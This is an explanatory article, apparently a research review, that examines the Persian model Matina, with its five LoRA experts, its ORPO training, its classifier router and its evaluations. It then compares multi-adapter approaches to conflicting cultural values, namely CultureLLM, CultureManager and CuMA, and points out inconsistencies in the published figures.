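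Three of the five experts began with continued pretraining on parts of the Matina corpus, which contains 72.9 billion tokens of Persian text. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues describe the corpus in a separate paper, and Iran's National Artificial Intelligence Organization helped to fund it. Most of the text comes from two public web collections, CulturaX and MADLAD-400, and the rest comes from books, academic papers, social media and the team's own web crawl. Cleaning removed nearly 70 per cent of CulturaX's Persian documents. The team then automatically tagged the corpus by subject so they could select text for each expert.

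They also tested whether continued pretraining was worthwhile. For cooking and for social and political questions, they fine-tuned one model directly and another after continued pretraining, and annotators compared the answers. Continued pretraining helped in both subjects. It helped more in cooking, where annotators preferred the model that had it nearly twice as often as the other, although it had seen only 15 million tokens. The model for social and political questions had seen 1.1 billion. The amount of text evidently wasn't the deciding factor, perhaps because recipes repeat the same kinds of fact while political writing ranges widely.

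The settings for the finished experts differ a good deal. A pass is one run through the whole training set.

| Expert | Rank | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation (ORPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culinary | 128 | 15 million tokens, 3 passes | 93,328 examples, 3 passes | 10,900 pairs, 1 pass |
| Tourism | 256 | 60 million tokens, 4 passes | 56,074 examples, 6 passes | none |
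| Socio-cultural | 128 | 1.2 billion tokens, 1 pass | none | 90,520 pairs, 1 pass |
| Translation | 32 | none | 340,000 examples, 1 pass | none |
| Summarisation | 32 | none | 103,200 examples, 4 passes | none |

The culinary expert used only 93,328 of its 134,724 examples. Five annotators scored samples from each method for diversity and new information, and the team dropped the repetitive or weaker sets.

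The task experts have low ranks and were trained with a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0001 for fine-tuning the culinary and tourism experts. This makes sense if the base model could already translate and summarise to some degree, whereas the cultural experts had to store new facts. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 32 has one sixty-fourth as many weights as the matrix, and one of rank 256 has an eighth. All five experts together would have 28 per cent as many, compared with 2 per cent for five experts of rank 8. In every expert α is twice the rank, so the correction BA is always multiplied by 2.

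Hosseinbeigi and colleagues found these settings by trial and error. After each training run, they tried the model on 20 to 30 prompts. If it made no serious errors, human reviewers compared its answers with those of earlier versions, and the best version went on to the next stage. A first check this small would miss many faults. The team argues that the variety of settings supports training separate experts, since a single adapter would have to use one rank and one learning rate for everything.

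Several of the paper's numbers conflict. The table above lists 90,520 preference pairs for the socio-cultural expert, but elsewhere the paper gives 65,630. The larger figure is the sum of the keyword, document and Evol-Instruct examples (30,660 + 30,720 + 29,140). The smaller one matches no combination of the three and may date from an earlier run. The paper also gives two figures for the culinary expert, 10,900 and 6,380 pairs.

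The paper's introduction gives the size of Matina's training data as 264,980,480 tokens, but continued pretraining for the socio-cultural expert alone used 1.2 billion. An appendix gives the same 264,980,480 tokens for a different model, which the team built on Google's Gemma with a single adapter. The introduction probably repeats the Gemma number by mistake.

These conflicts don't change how the system works, but they affect anyone trying to reproduce it or judge how much data a culture requires, since 90,520 pairs is 38 per cent more than 65,630. Checking the data could settle some of them. In September 2025, an account named Matina AI on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, listed an instruction-tuning dataset and an alignment dataset. It listed only two models, neither of them a Llama expert, so outsiders could inspect the examples but not download the experts there.

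### How ORPO learns from a pair

Fine-tuning a model on good answers alone can also make bad answers more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model on only the preferred answers from a set of pairs and found that the probability of the rejected answers rose by a similar amount, because nothing in the training penalized them.

Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a penalty for this to ordinary fine-tuning:

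loss = −log P(preferred) + λ × log(1 + 1/OR)

P is the probability the model gives an answer, averaged over its tokens (as a geometric mean) so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss, which falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely. In the second, OR is the odds ratio:

OR = [P(preferred) / (1 − P(preferred))] ÷ [P(rejected) / (1 − P(rejected))]

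The constant λ sets the weight of the comparison. It appears to be the "beta" in Matina's table of settings, which is 0.1 for the culinary expert and 0.07 for the socio-cultural one.

Suppose both answers have a probability of 0.6. The odds ratio is 1, the first term is 0.51 and the second is 0.1 × 0.69, for a total loss of 0.58. If training lowers the rejected answer to 0.2, the odds ratio rises to 6 and the loss falls only slightly, to 0.53. If training instead raises the preferred answer to 0.8 and leaves the rejected one at 0.6, the loss falls to 0.25. Because λ is only 0.1, the expert learns mainly by imitating the preferred answers. The "gold" answers, whose origin is not stated, therefore probably shaped the socio-cultural expert more than the rejected non-Iranian answers did, although the rejected answers are the more striking part of Matina's method.

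This expert could skip a separate fine-tuning stage because ORPO's imitation term builds fine-tuning into the method. The more common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), usually follows fine-tuning as a separate step. It compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen earlier version, the reference model, and rewards the model for moving towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. According to *ORPO*, DPO requires four computations per pair, two for each model, while ORPO requires two. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares several preference methods, also identifies the lack of a reference model and the built-in fine-tuning term as ORPO's main differences from DPO. Dropping the reference model saves less memory for low-rank experts, since the two versions DPO uses can share one frozen base model and differ only in their adapters.

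Hosseinbeigi and colleagues tried ORPO, DPO and an older reinforcement-learning method, PPO. They dropped DPO because it "showed instability", but give no figures or further details, and they report no result for PPO. One possible cause of the instability is that DPO had no fine-tuned socio-cultural expert to start from. The evidence from Hong and colleagues is mixed. When they applied fine-tuning and then DPO to Llama-2, the model's output was too poor to evaluate, but so was its output after fine-tuning alone, so DPO may not have been the cause. When an automatic judge scored three small models, ORPO beat DPO in 70.9 per cent of comparisons on the largest but lost more often than it won on the smallest.

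ORPO can also make a model's answers less varied than DPO does, which is a drawback for questions of value. When Iranians are divided on a question, a model that settles on one answer hides the division. Hong and colleagues sampled several answers to the same prompt and measured how similar they were in meaning, with 1 as the closest match. For Microsoft's Phi-2, similarity was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after DPO. For Llama-2 the difference was tiny, at 0.90 and 0.89.

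A further experiment suggests that the learning can be shallow. Barati and colleagues used ORPO to update Google's Gemma 3 27B on recent events, with the model's outdated answers as rejected examples and corrected versions as preferred ones. It learned to name Masoud Pezeshkian as Iran's president but still could not describe his earlier career accurately. Its average on a general knowledge test fell from 68.9 to 66.9. A model could similarly learn the approved answer about a custom without learning when the custom applies. Matina's socio-cultural expert should do better than the updated Gemma because it was first trained on 1.2 billion tokens on related subjects.

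### Choosing the expert

The classifier is XLM-RoBERTa, a separate multilingual model that the team chose for its strength in Persian and trained to label prompts by subject. The system then loads the matching adapter and merges it into the base model before generating an answer. The label "other" covers prompts outside the experts' subjects, such as a request to fix a computer program, and the base model answers these unchanged.

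The training data comprised 87,634 "other" prompts, 85,872 culinary, 57,415 tourism and 37,079 socio-cultural. To stop the classifier from favouring the larger classes, the team weighted errors on the rarer ones more heavily. They also relabelled 20 per cent of the subject-specific prompts as "other", to help with unfamiliar and task-specific requests. If the published counts date from after this change, about 45,000 of the "other" examples, more than half, were originally prompts about food, travel or society. The paper does not explain how the team selected them. Relabelling only requests such as "translate this recipe" would be sensible, but relabelling at random would make the classifier less certain about ordinary cooking questions.

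On a specially prepared test set, the classifier chose the correct label 93.8 per cent of the time, so it misrouted about one prompt in sixteen. Some of these errors are worse than others. If a question about taarof is labelled "other", the base model answers it, perhaps only generically, but if it is labelled "tourism", it goes to an adapter that has altered the model for a different purpose. The accuracy figure counts both errors equally, and it applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. The error rate could be higher for real questions that span two subjects, such as how a guest should refuse more rice.

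It is also unclear how prompts reach the two task experts, translation and summarisation. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues name translation as one of the classifier's labels but list no translation prompts in its training data, and summarisation appears in neither place. Taken literally, this means the classifier can't choose the summarisation expert, so a request to summarise an article about Isfahan would go to the tourism expert or the unchanged base model. The team may have left some data out of the list, or the deployed system may have let users pick a task themselves. Even with complete data, one label per prompt would suit these experts poorly because three cover subjects and two cover tasks. For example, a request to translate a recipe belongs to both the culinary and the translation expert.

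## What did the tests of the Persian model show?

People who compared Matina's answers with those of its base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, usually preferred Matina's, especially on social norms, but the tests can't show whether this is because of its separate experts or simply its Persian training data. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues ran three evaluations: a blind comparison by human judges for the three cultural experts, automatic grading for the two task experts, and a trial of the whole system with 20 users.

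### The blind comparison

For each cultural subject, the team prepared 300 questions that were not in the training data. The expert for that subject and the base model both answered them. At least three human judges compared each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the majority decided the result.

| Subject | Matina won | Tie | Base model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 60.6% | 20.9% | 18.5% |
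| Travel | 61.7% | 14.0% | 24.3% |
| Social norms | 80.5% | 12.1% | 7.4% |

Matina won 77 per cent of the comparisons on cooking, 72 per cent on travel and 92 per cent on social norms, excluding ties. With 300 questions per subject, chance in the choice of questions could move Matina's share by only about five points either way, so these margins are too wide to be chance. The paper's text puts the base model's share at "about 30%" in all three subjects, which conflicts with the chart. The chart is probably right, since its percentages add up to 100 for each subject.

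The judges agreed with one another fairly well. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.72 on smaller sets of questions that the team used before the main test. If two judges each chose win, tie and loss 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the time, they would agree on 44 per cent of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.72 would mean that they agreed on about 84 per cent.

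Some features of the test favoured Matina. Part of the cooking set came from the same pool of instructions as the training data, though the team kept overlap to a minimum. GPT-4o wrote other questions from seeds, some of which came from the training set. Matina's experts, unlike the base model, had therefore been trained on similar questions. The team also replaced questions that evaluators reported as problematic during the test, but did not state how many.

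The judges also saw a "gold" answer to each question, and closeness to it was one of their criteria. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues don't say who wrote these answers. If they came from the same sources as the training data, the experts were also trained on similar answers. A gold answer helps judges catch mistakes on a factual question, such as how long to soak mung beans. On a question of opinion, such as whether a young couple should live near the husband's parents, judging by closeness to the gold answer favours responses that share its opinion.

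Several other criteria, including structure, length and command of Persian, had little to do with culture. The culinary expert was specially trained to structure its answers, and the base model wrote fairly poor Persian, which Meta does not officially support in Llama 3.1. *Advancing Persian LLM Evaluation* (Hosseinbeigi, Rohani and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author, used GPT-4o to rate the Persian writing of several small models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.63 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for Aya-23-8B, a model of the same size that does support Persian. Some of Matina's wins may therefore reflect better Persian rather than better knowledge of Iran. Aya would have been harder to beat, and a comparison with it would have revealed more about Matina's grasp of the culture.

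### Grading by GPT-4o mini

For translation and summarisation, GPT-4o mini scored the answers to 200 test items per task, this time without gold answers. Averaged over five criteria, Matina's summaries scored 8.50 out of 10 and the base model's 7.15. The largest gain was in coverage, from 6.36 to 8.27. Averaged over four criteria, Matina's translations scored 7.69 and the base model's 6.92.

In translation, cultural relevance improved most, from 6.24 to 7.70, while fluency rose only from 6.76 to 7.12. This result is hard to trust because GPT-4o mini gave the scores, and Hosseinbeigi and colleagues themselves call models like GPT-4 unreliable judges of culture, which is why they used people for the blind comparison. They tested GPT-4o mini's familiarity with Persian beforehand but don't report the results. In *Advancing Persian LLM Evaluation*, its choices between pairs of Persian answers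 matched human choices with a kappa of only 0.41, compared with 0.54 for the full GPT-4o.

GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o had also written the Persian in about four-fifths of the translation expert's training examples. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that model judges favour models trained on text from the judge itself or its model family, so GPT-4o mini may have favoured translations that resembled its own.

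This explanation fits the summaries less well. About nine-tenths of the summarisation expert's examples came from public datasets, yet it gained more, 1.35 points compared with 0.77. For summaries, the bigger concern is that the test items came from the same collection of instructions as the training examples, so the expert had already learned to write the kind of summary found in that collection.

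### Twenty users and four systems

Only the third evaluation included the router. Twenty people with backgrounds such as computer science, law and graphic design put their own questions to four systems: Matina, its base model, and versions of both with 70 billion weights. The team made the larger Matina by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and using it with the same kind of classifier. The users marked each answer as liked or disliked and then rated it from 1 to 10, based only on how satisfied they were.

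| System | Likes | Dislikes | Share liked | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 126 | 174 | 42% | 4.61 |
| Matina 8B | 261 | 187 | 58% | 6.01 |
| Llama 70B | 180 | 191 | 49% | 5.01 |
| Matina 70B | 294 | 135 | 69% | 6.68 |

Tuning raised the average user rating by 1.40 points for the small model and 1.67 for the large one. Switching from the small model to the large one, which is almost nine times the size, raised it by only 0.40 without tuning. This may be the paper's most useful result for a developer with a limited budget, because users rated the small tuned model higher than the large untuned one, and it is much cheaper to run. The users chose their own questions, so the result can't come from test questions that the team had modelled on the training data.

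However, the vote totals range from 300 to 448, when they should be about equal because users saw all four answers to every question. Perhaps users skipped some votes, in which case at least 148 of the base model's answers received no vote. If users would have liked all of those answers, which is unlikely, the base model's share would be 61 per cent, slightly above Matina's. The paper also doesn't report how much ratings varied between users, which matters with only 20 people.

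Another table breaks human ratings down by area.

| Area | Llama 8B | Matina 8B | Llama 70B | Matina 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3.21 | 5.73 | 4.18 | 7.58 |
| Travel | 3.49 | 5.42 | 4.97 | 7.27 |
| Social norms | 4.14 | 5.78 | 4.85 | 7.18 |
| Translation | 5.12 | 5.93 | 6.72 | 7.11 |
| Summarisation | 4.65 | 5.62 | 5.50 | 6.94 |

These ratings, taken at face value, suggest that tuning helped most where the base model lacked facts. Matina 8B scored 1.55 points higher than the untuned 70B model on cooking but lower on translation, which larger models tend to do well without tuning.

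But the two tables are hard to reconcile. Matina 8B's overall rating of 6.01 is higher than its rating in any of the five areas, while Matina 70B's overall rating of 6.68 is lower than its rating in any of them. Questions outside the five areas could explain this only if they raised the small model's average and lowered the large one's, so the tables more likely come from different sets of ratings. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues don't describe how they collected the ratings by area.

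The team also takes the users' satisfaction as evidence that the classifier sends prompts to the right experts. That may be true, but users can like an answer from the wrong expert. To measure the classifier's contribution, the team would have needed to compare it with another way of choosing among the same experts, such as picking one at random.

### Several experts, or just better data?

Matina differs from its base model mainly in that it was trained on hundreds of thousands of Persian examples and that this training was divided among five experts. To separate the effects of these two changes, the team would have had to compare Matina with a single adapter trained on all five experts' data, using the same base model. They did not report such a test, and they argue for separate experts on the grounds that different settings suited each one.

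In the blind comparison, the team matched each subject to its expert in advance, so the test involved no choice among experts. In effect, it compared three single adapters, one at a time, with no adapter. The results are good evidence that an adapter trained on suitable Persian data gives answers about Iran that Persian-speaking judges prefer, but they don't show whether five adapters are better than one.

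Other evidence also points to the data. Barati and colleagues improved Matina's answers by adding search-based training examples while keeping the separate experts. Their test had a better safeguard than the main blind comparison, because none of the five people who wrote its questions had helped write the seeds for the new examples.

An appendix to the Matina paper describes the closest thing to a single-adapter version, in which Google's Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, went through continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO with one adapter. Human evaluators preferred its answers to those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 67 per cent of cases, called 27 per cent a tie and preferred Llama's in 6 per cent. Against the same Llama model, the three Llama-based cultural experts won 68 per cent, tied 16 per cent and lost 17 per cent, averaged over their subjects. One adapter therefore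 appears to have done about as well as three, with fewer losses.

This comparison changes the base model as well as the number of adapters, and Gemma may have been better at Persian before tuning. When GPT-4o mini compared the tuned Gemma with the original, it scored them 7.0 and 6.8, so tuning may have added little. The paper reports no human comparison of the two. It also doesn't describe the questions used for Gemma, which may have differed from those in the main test.

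In the appendix, the tuned Gemma's five ratings by area match Matina 8B's in the table above to the second decimal place. Human raters are unlikely to give two different models the same five averages, so the team probably copied one set into the wrong table. If the ratings belong to Gemma, that would explain why Matina 8B's overall rating is higher than all five, but not the mismatch for the 70B model. Until the team corrects the error, Matina 8B's ratings by area are too doubtful to use in comparing the two designs.

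### Later work and outside tests

No outside group seems to have published a test of Matina. *Advancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Persian* (Hosseinbeigi, Shalchian and colleagues, 2026) introduced two more models with Matina in their names, but these help to search for documents and are not new versions of the expert system.

One suitable test is PeKA, which *Advancing Persian LLM Evaluation* introduced. Its 3,600 multiple-choice questions come from a popular Iranian quiz game and cover Iranian history, food, films and other subjects. Because each question has a fixed answer, scoring requires no judge. Llama 3.1 8B answered 44 per cent correctly, its 70B version 62 per cent and GPT-4o 82 per cent. The Matina paper refers readers to *Advancing Persian LLM Evaluation* for results on earlier Persian models, but Matina isn't in that paper's tables. Testing Matina on PeKA would show how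 much of the gap in factual knowledge between the 8B and 70B models its cultural training closes.

Sakhaeirad and colleagues wrote paired scenes that would better test the model's grasp of social norms. They found that Dorna2, which has the same base model as Matina, had become too ready to approve of behaviour that breaks Iranian customs. Matina's socio-cultural expert could have the same fault and still win most comparisons with its base model, because the judges did not score the recognition of violations separately.

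### The missing experiment

A fair test of the five-expert design would compare three systems, all built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on the same examples:

- one adapter trained on all the data
- five experts with the classifier choosing among them
- five experts with a person choosing the correct one

If the single adapter did as well as the hand-picked experts, the data would account for Matina's gains. If the hand-picked experts did better but the system with the classifier did not, separate training would help, but routing errors would cancel the benefit. If both expert systems beat the single adapter, that would support Matina's design. The single adapter might do worse because of interference, where learning recipes, for example, worsens what it has learned about social norms.

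Testing the single adapter at ranks 256 and 576 would show whether any difference between its results and those of Matina's five experts came from its size. The experts' ranks (128, 256, 128, 32 and 32) add up to 576, but only one expert acts on any prompt, and the largest has rank 256. The single adapter's learning rate and other settings should also be tuned as much as the experts' were.

Iranians outside the team should write the questions without seeing the training data. Some questions should span two subjects, such as what food a guest should take to a family dinner, and some should fall outside all five areas. These questions are the most likely to cause routing errors. Judges should compare the tuned systems' answers directly, without reference answers on matters of opinion.

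The test would also need more questions than the original one, because two tuned systems will probably differ less than a tuned system and its base model. With 300 questions, leaving out ties, one system would have to win about 56 per cent of them to rule out an even split at the usual 95 per cent level. Detecting a 53 to 47 split would take about 1,100 questions.

The team trained its 8B models on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors, a setup that a university group can afford. The datasets that Matina AI posted in 2025 could let others train both designs without access to the original experts.

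## How can one model serve cultures whose norms conflict?

Matina's experts all serve one country, so they seldom have to give different answers to the same question, but a model for several countries often does. For example, one World Values Survey question is whether men make better political leaders than women. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) used "strongly agree" as the training answer for Arabic culture and "disagree" for English-speaking culture, which the United States represented.

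When a model trains on conflicting answers from two cultures, each example shifts the weights to make its own answer more likely, which partly reverses the other's effect. If the prompt doesn't identify the culture, the model can at best learn how common each answer is. With equal numbers of both, it would give each a probability of one half and often be wrong for either group. If the prompt does name the culture, the model can in principle learn both answers, but they share the same weights, so learning one may still damage the other. This is called interference, and several recent systems try to prevent it by using different weights for different cultures.

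### CultureLLM: a model for each culture

Li and colleagues chose 50 survey questions on seven topics, including religion, migration and security. They defined nine cultures by language and represented each with the average answers from one or two countries, such as Jordan and Iraq for Arabic culture and Mexico and Argentina for Spanish-speaking culture. Each culture therefore has only one answer per question, so the training data don't show disagreement within a culture.

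Fifty questions are too few for fine-tuning, so GPT-4 reworded each one in several ways and replaced some words with synonyms, while the answer stayed the same. A filter removed rewordings that changed the meaning, but it missed some. In one published example, making one's parents proud became bringing them "vanity". About 500 reworded questions per culture gave the best results, and scores fell with 1,000.

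Li and colleagues used this data to fine-tune GPT-3.5 separately for each culture, for about six dollars per culture. They also trained one pooled model on all nine sets, with a sentence before each example stating its culture. They tested the models on 59 sets of texts in the nine languages, mostly by asking whether a text contained hate speech, spam or something similar. The separate models beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent on average, and the pooled model by a little over 4 per cent.

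Li and colleagues suggest that data from different cultures had become entangled in the pooled model. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the tests covered content moderation rather than the values on which the cultures disagreed. The pooled model was also trained on nine times as many examples, which may have hurt its performance, since too many reworded questions had already lowered scores for single cultures.

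### CultureManager: an adapter for each culture

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, saw two weaknesses in this approach. Training a model on survey questions, such as one about the importance of family, prepares it poorly for spotting offensive language, and training on several cultures at once seems to make the model confuse them. Their system, CultureManager, trains a separate LoRA adapter for each culture on examples in the target task's format.

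The developer supplies the cultures, the task names and some unlabelled sample inputs. GPT-4o turns these into web searches, such as one on how traditional Chinese values affect perceptions of gender. A search agent retrieves and summarises the pages. GPT-4o then converts the summaries into about 1,000 labelled examples per culture, which nobody checks by hand.

The router requires no training. The system shows the base model a text and a list of cultures, and asks it to choose the best fit based on the text's language, expressions and context. The answer activates one adapter, or none if it is "Others". This is hard routing, as in Matina, but here the base model does the classifying.

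Zhang and colleagues tested the system on ten tasks, two for each of five cultures, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model. The table gives the average F1 for each culture. F1, here out of 100, combines the proportion of a model's flags that were correct with the proportion of texts deserving a flag that it caught. "Prompting" adds an instruction based on anthropological methods, and "task tuning" trains directly on each task's own data. The next two columns show results from Li and colleagues' method of rewording survey questions.

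| Culture | Base model | Prompting | Task tuning | Reworded survey, one culture | Reworded survey, pooled | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 30.8 | 31.8 | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 55.1 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 46.8 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 61.7 |

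CultureManager has the best average for every culture except Spanish, where task tuning did slightly better. Prompting clearly beat it on Arabic offensive language, 76.2 to 69.4. Some of its leads are very small. On Chinese gender bias, it scored 35.63 and the pooled survey model scored 35.54, with a standard deviation of about 15 points for both across five training runs. On true-or-false questions about five countries, with a different base model, it scored highest for four but scored below the pooled survey model for Spain.

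The two survey columns provide a test of interference, but the results only partly support the theory. With reworded survey questions, pooling the cultures raised the score for Arabic, Bengali and Chinese and lowered it for Spanish and Turkish. The average over all five was 50.2 for the pooled model and 47.9 for the single-culture models. With the original questions, pooling lowered the score for four of the five cultures, and the average fell from 43.5 to 39.9. In both cases the pooled set was five times as large as a single-culture set, so the comparison cannot separate any harm from conflicting answers from any benefit of more data.

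The most direct evidence for separate adapters is that a version of CultureManager with one model trained on all the synthetic data did worse than the version with an adapter for each culture. The drop in performance was larger than the drop from pooling survey data, but Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra drop to the variety of task formats. If they are right, much of the interference may come from combining different tasks, such as detecting spam in Turkish and detecting stereotypes in Spanish, rather than from conflicts between Turkish and Spanish norms.

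The router chose the right culture more than 95 per cent of the time on most tasks but was less accurate on spam, which contains fewer cultural clues. These figures probably overstate how well it recognises culture, because the ten tasks come from datasets in five languages and a router could score highly by recognising the language alone. It would have far fewer clues if people in Spain and Mexico typed the same Spanish question.

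Zhang and colleagues also tried a larger base model, Llama-3.3-70B, on two cultures. On the Arabic tasks, CultureManager scored 67.6, barely above the 67.2 from prompting. On the Bengali tasks, tuning still helped: the untuned 70B model scored 33.0, worse than the 8B model, and CultureManager raised this to 50.7.

### CuMA: routing by who is asking

*CUMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the router a profile of the user as well as the text, so that it can distinguish people who type the same words. The method, CuMA (Cultural Mixture of Adapters), turns attributes such as age, gender, country, education, religion, ethnicity and employment into a short description, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A small frozen model converts this description into an embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors, which gives the router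 some basis for handling an unfamiliar profile.

In each layer, the router joins the profile's vector to the vector for the current token and computes a score for each of eight experts:

s = W[h, e]

Here h is the token's vector, e is the profile's vector and W is the router's trained matrix. The router sends the token to the two highest-scoring experts and combines their outputs with softmax weights. Each expert is a set of LoRA adapters on two of the attention matrices in every layer. The router and the experts train together, with a load-balancing penalty. No expert is assigned to a country, so any specialisation has to develop during training.

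With a single matrix, the score is the sum of one part that depends on the text and another that depends on the profile. A Thai profile would then change an expert's score by the same amount for a question about divorce as for one about algebra. The paper's appendix instead describes the router as a small two-layer network, which can learn that a profile matters for some questions and not for others. The router's choices suggest that it did learn this. When different groups asked the same mathematics question, 76.4 per cent of the chosen experts were the same. For survey questions the overlap was 18.2 per cent, slightly less than the 25 per cent expected if each pair of experts were drawn at random from the eight.

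### Measuring the distance between answers

Sun and colleagues trained and tested CuMA on 500,000 examples from WorldValuesBench, the benchmark drawn from the World Values Survey. Each example contains a respondent's profile, a question and the answer to predict. Accuracy, the share of answers the model predicts correctly, can't reach 100 per cent because two people with the same profile may answer differently.

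Accuracy also depends only on the model's first choice, so Sun and colleagues report earth mover's distance (also called Wasserstein distance) too. Suppose that 50 per cent of a group strongly agree with a statement, 30 per cent agree, 20 per cent disagree and nobody strongly disagrees. One model puts all its probability on "strongly agree", while a second gives the four answers probabilities of 50, 30, 20 and 0 per cent. Both have the same first choice, which is right for half the group. Matching the first model's answers to the group's would mean moving 30 per cent of the probability by one step and 20 per cent by two, so its distance is 0.7 steps, while the second model's is zero.

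| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B | Trainable weights, as share of base model | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 32.42% | 0.3967 |
| Profile in the prompt | 0% | 37.06% | 0.3105 |
| Three sample answers in the prompt | 0% | 27.50% | 0.2507 |
| One LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 0.37% | 34.30% | 0.2537 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.25% | 0.2205 |
| MixLoRA | 3.01% | 45.20% | 0.2440 |
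| HydraLoRA | 2.31% | 46.50% | 0.2350 |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53% | 48.90% | 0.1903 |
| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15% | 50.46% | 0.1870 |

CuMA did best on both measures, and the results on a second base model, Qwen3-8B, were similar. Having both measures helps because a method can do poorly on one and better on the other. The method with three sample answers was less accurate than the untuned model but came slightly closer to the human distribution than the single LoRA adapter did.

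Full fine-tuning scored lower than CuMA despite having far more trainable weights, so size alone can't explain the difference. Size could contribute to CuMA's advantage over the single adapter, however. The larger CuMA has eleven times as many trainable weights as the single adapter, and the smaller one has about four times as many. Going by the published percentages, the smaller CuMA's eight experts together are only about as large as the single adapter, and the router accounts for the remaining three-quarters or so of its trainable weights.

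The single adapter's result looks too low to be a fair benchmark. After training on hundreds of thousands of survey answers, it was less than two points more accurate than the base model, and less accurate than the base model with a profile in the prompt. The learning rate may be the cause, since a study by He and colleagues found that it matters more than any other LoRA setting. Sun and colleagues list one rate for this stage of the Llama experiments, 0.000005, which is a twentieth of the rate for fine-tuning Matina's culinary and tourism experts. With a rate four times higher on Qwen, the single adapter gained 8.4 points over the base model.

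The paper's main table also appears to contain a mistake. On Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from people in five countries, the single adapter has the same accuracy (38.53 per cent) and F1 (30.50) on Llama as on Qwen. The scores for DoRA, a variant of LoRA, also match across the two models. Two different base models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so some of these numbers are probably in the wrong place.

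Sun and colleagues also tested the answers CuMA writes. GPT-4o, shown a user's profile, preferred the Qwen version's answers to the base model's in 78.2 per cent of comparisons on Community Alignment and 76.8 per cent on PRISM, which contains conversations with people from 75 countries. GPT-4o had also supplied the rewards in the last stage of this version's training, so CuMA had been trained to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly. The rival methods had the same advantage, and the best of them, HydraLoRA, reached 73.6 and 70.4 per cent. Five researchers checked 100 samples and preferred CuMA's answer to the base model's 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for HydraLoRA. With a sample that size, the six-point gap could be due to chance. The researchers also judged the answers against published profiles of each culture rather than as members of it.

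### What the profile contributes

CuMA receives the profile twice, through the router and as text in the prompt. To test how much the router's copy matters, Sun and colleagues ran experiments with Qwen in which they removed parts of the system in turn.

| Version | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full CuMA | 50.64% | 0.1876 |
| Router doesn't see the profile | 47.08% | 0.1965 |
| Same, and no load-balancing penalty | 45.26% | 0.2657 |
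| Router sees only the profile, and the prompt omits it | 44.26% | 0.3060 |
| No routing and no profile | 32.15% | 0.3518 |

Giving the router the profile raised accuracy by 3.56 points but improved distance very little. This is the cleanest estimate of how much CuMA's main idea helps, because the rest of the system stayed the same. The accuracy gain is much smaller than the 10.6-point gap between CuMA and the single adapter on Qwen.

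The same comparison weakens Sun and colleagues' suggestion that routers using only the text learn stereotypes, predicting a group's most common answer and missing the spread of answers. They base this on MixLoRA, which has such a router and had a distance of 0.2904 on Qwen. But CuMA without its profile-based routing also uses only the text, and its distance was only 0.1965. Most of the difference between CuMA and MixLoRA must therefore come from something else, such as where the adapters sit or how well the training settings suited each design.

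In the fourth row, the router lost access to the text and a generic instruction replaced the profile in the prompt, so either change could have caused the steep rise in distance. Sun and colleagues also tried soft merging, in which all eight experts act on every token. Accuracy fell by 2.56 points, to 48.08 per cent, which they take as evidence that cultures need separate weights. Soft merging still did better than full fine-tuning, which reached 45.54 per cent on Qwen.

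Another experiment tested CuMA on profiles it had not seen in training. Its accuracy fell from 50.64 to 48.10 per cent, while HydraLoRA's fell from 45.36 to 36.24 and the single adapter's from 40.06 to 32.40. Sun and colleagues sorted 65 countries into nine cultural clusters and, within each cluster, held back some combinations of attributes such as age, gender and education within a country. CuMA might have to answer for an older Thai woman with a degree after training on many other Thais. That is easier than generalising to unseen cultures, which is how Sun and colleagues describe the result. To test that, they would need to hold back all of Thailand, or the whole cluster. It is odd that the other methods lost so much accuracy when every individual attribute had appeared in training.

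The router also tended to select similar experts for countries with similar values. A plot of the routing patterns shows groups such as Confucian and African-Islamic countries, much like those on a well-known map of world values. The router may have learned this from the survey answers, or the similarity could have come from the embeddings alone. The profile names the person's country and religion, and the frozen embedding model already places related countries and religions close together.

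### The mean collapse theorem

Sun and colleagues support their design with a theorem that one set of weights, trained on data from groups with opposed values, will settle on an average that suits none of them. They call this mean collapse. The argument depends on several assumptions, which a simple example can illustrate. Two groups answer a ten-point question on whether divorce is justifiable, and each supplies half the data. One group's answers cluster around 2 and the other's around 8, each with a standard deviation of 1.

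The theorem first assumes that cultures form tight clusters that are far apart. The squared distance between two groups' centres, with distance measured in standard deviations within the groups, must be much greater than m, the number of dimensions in the model's internal vectors. In the divorce example, m is 1 and the squared distance is 36, so the condition holds. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the centres would have to be far more than 64 standard deviations apart. Sun and colleagues do not report measuring this distance for any pair of real groups.

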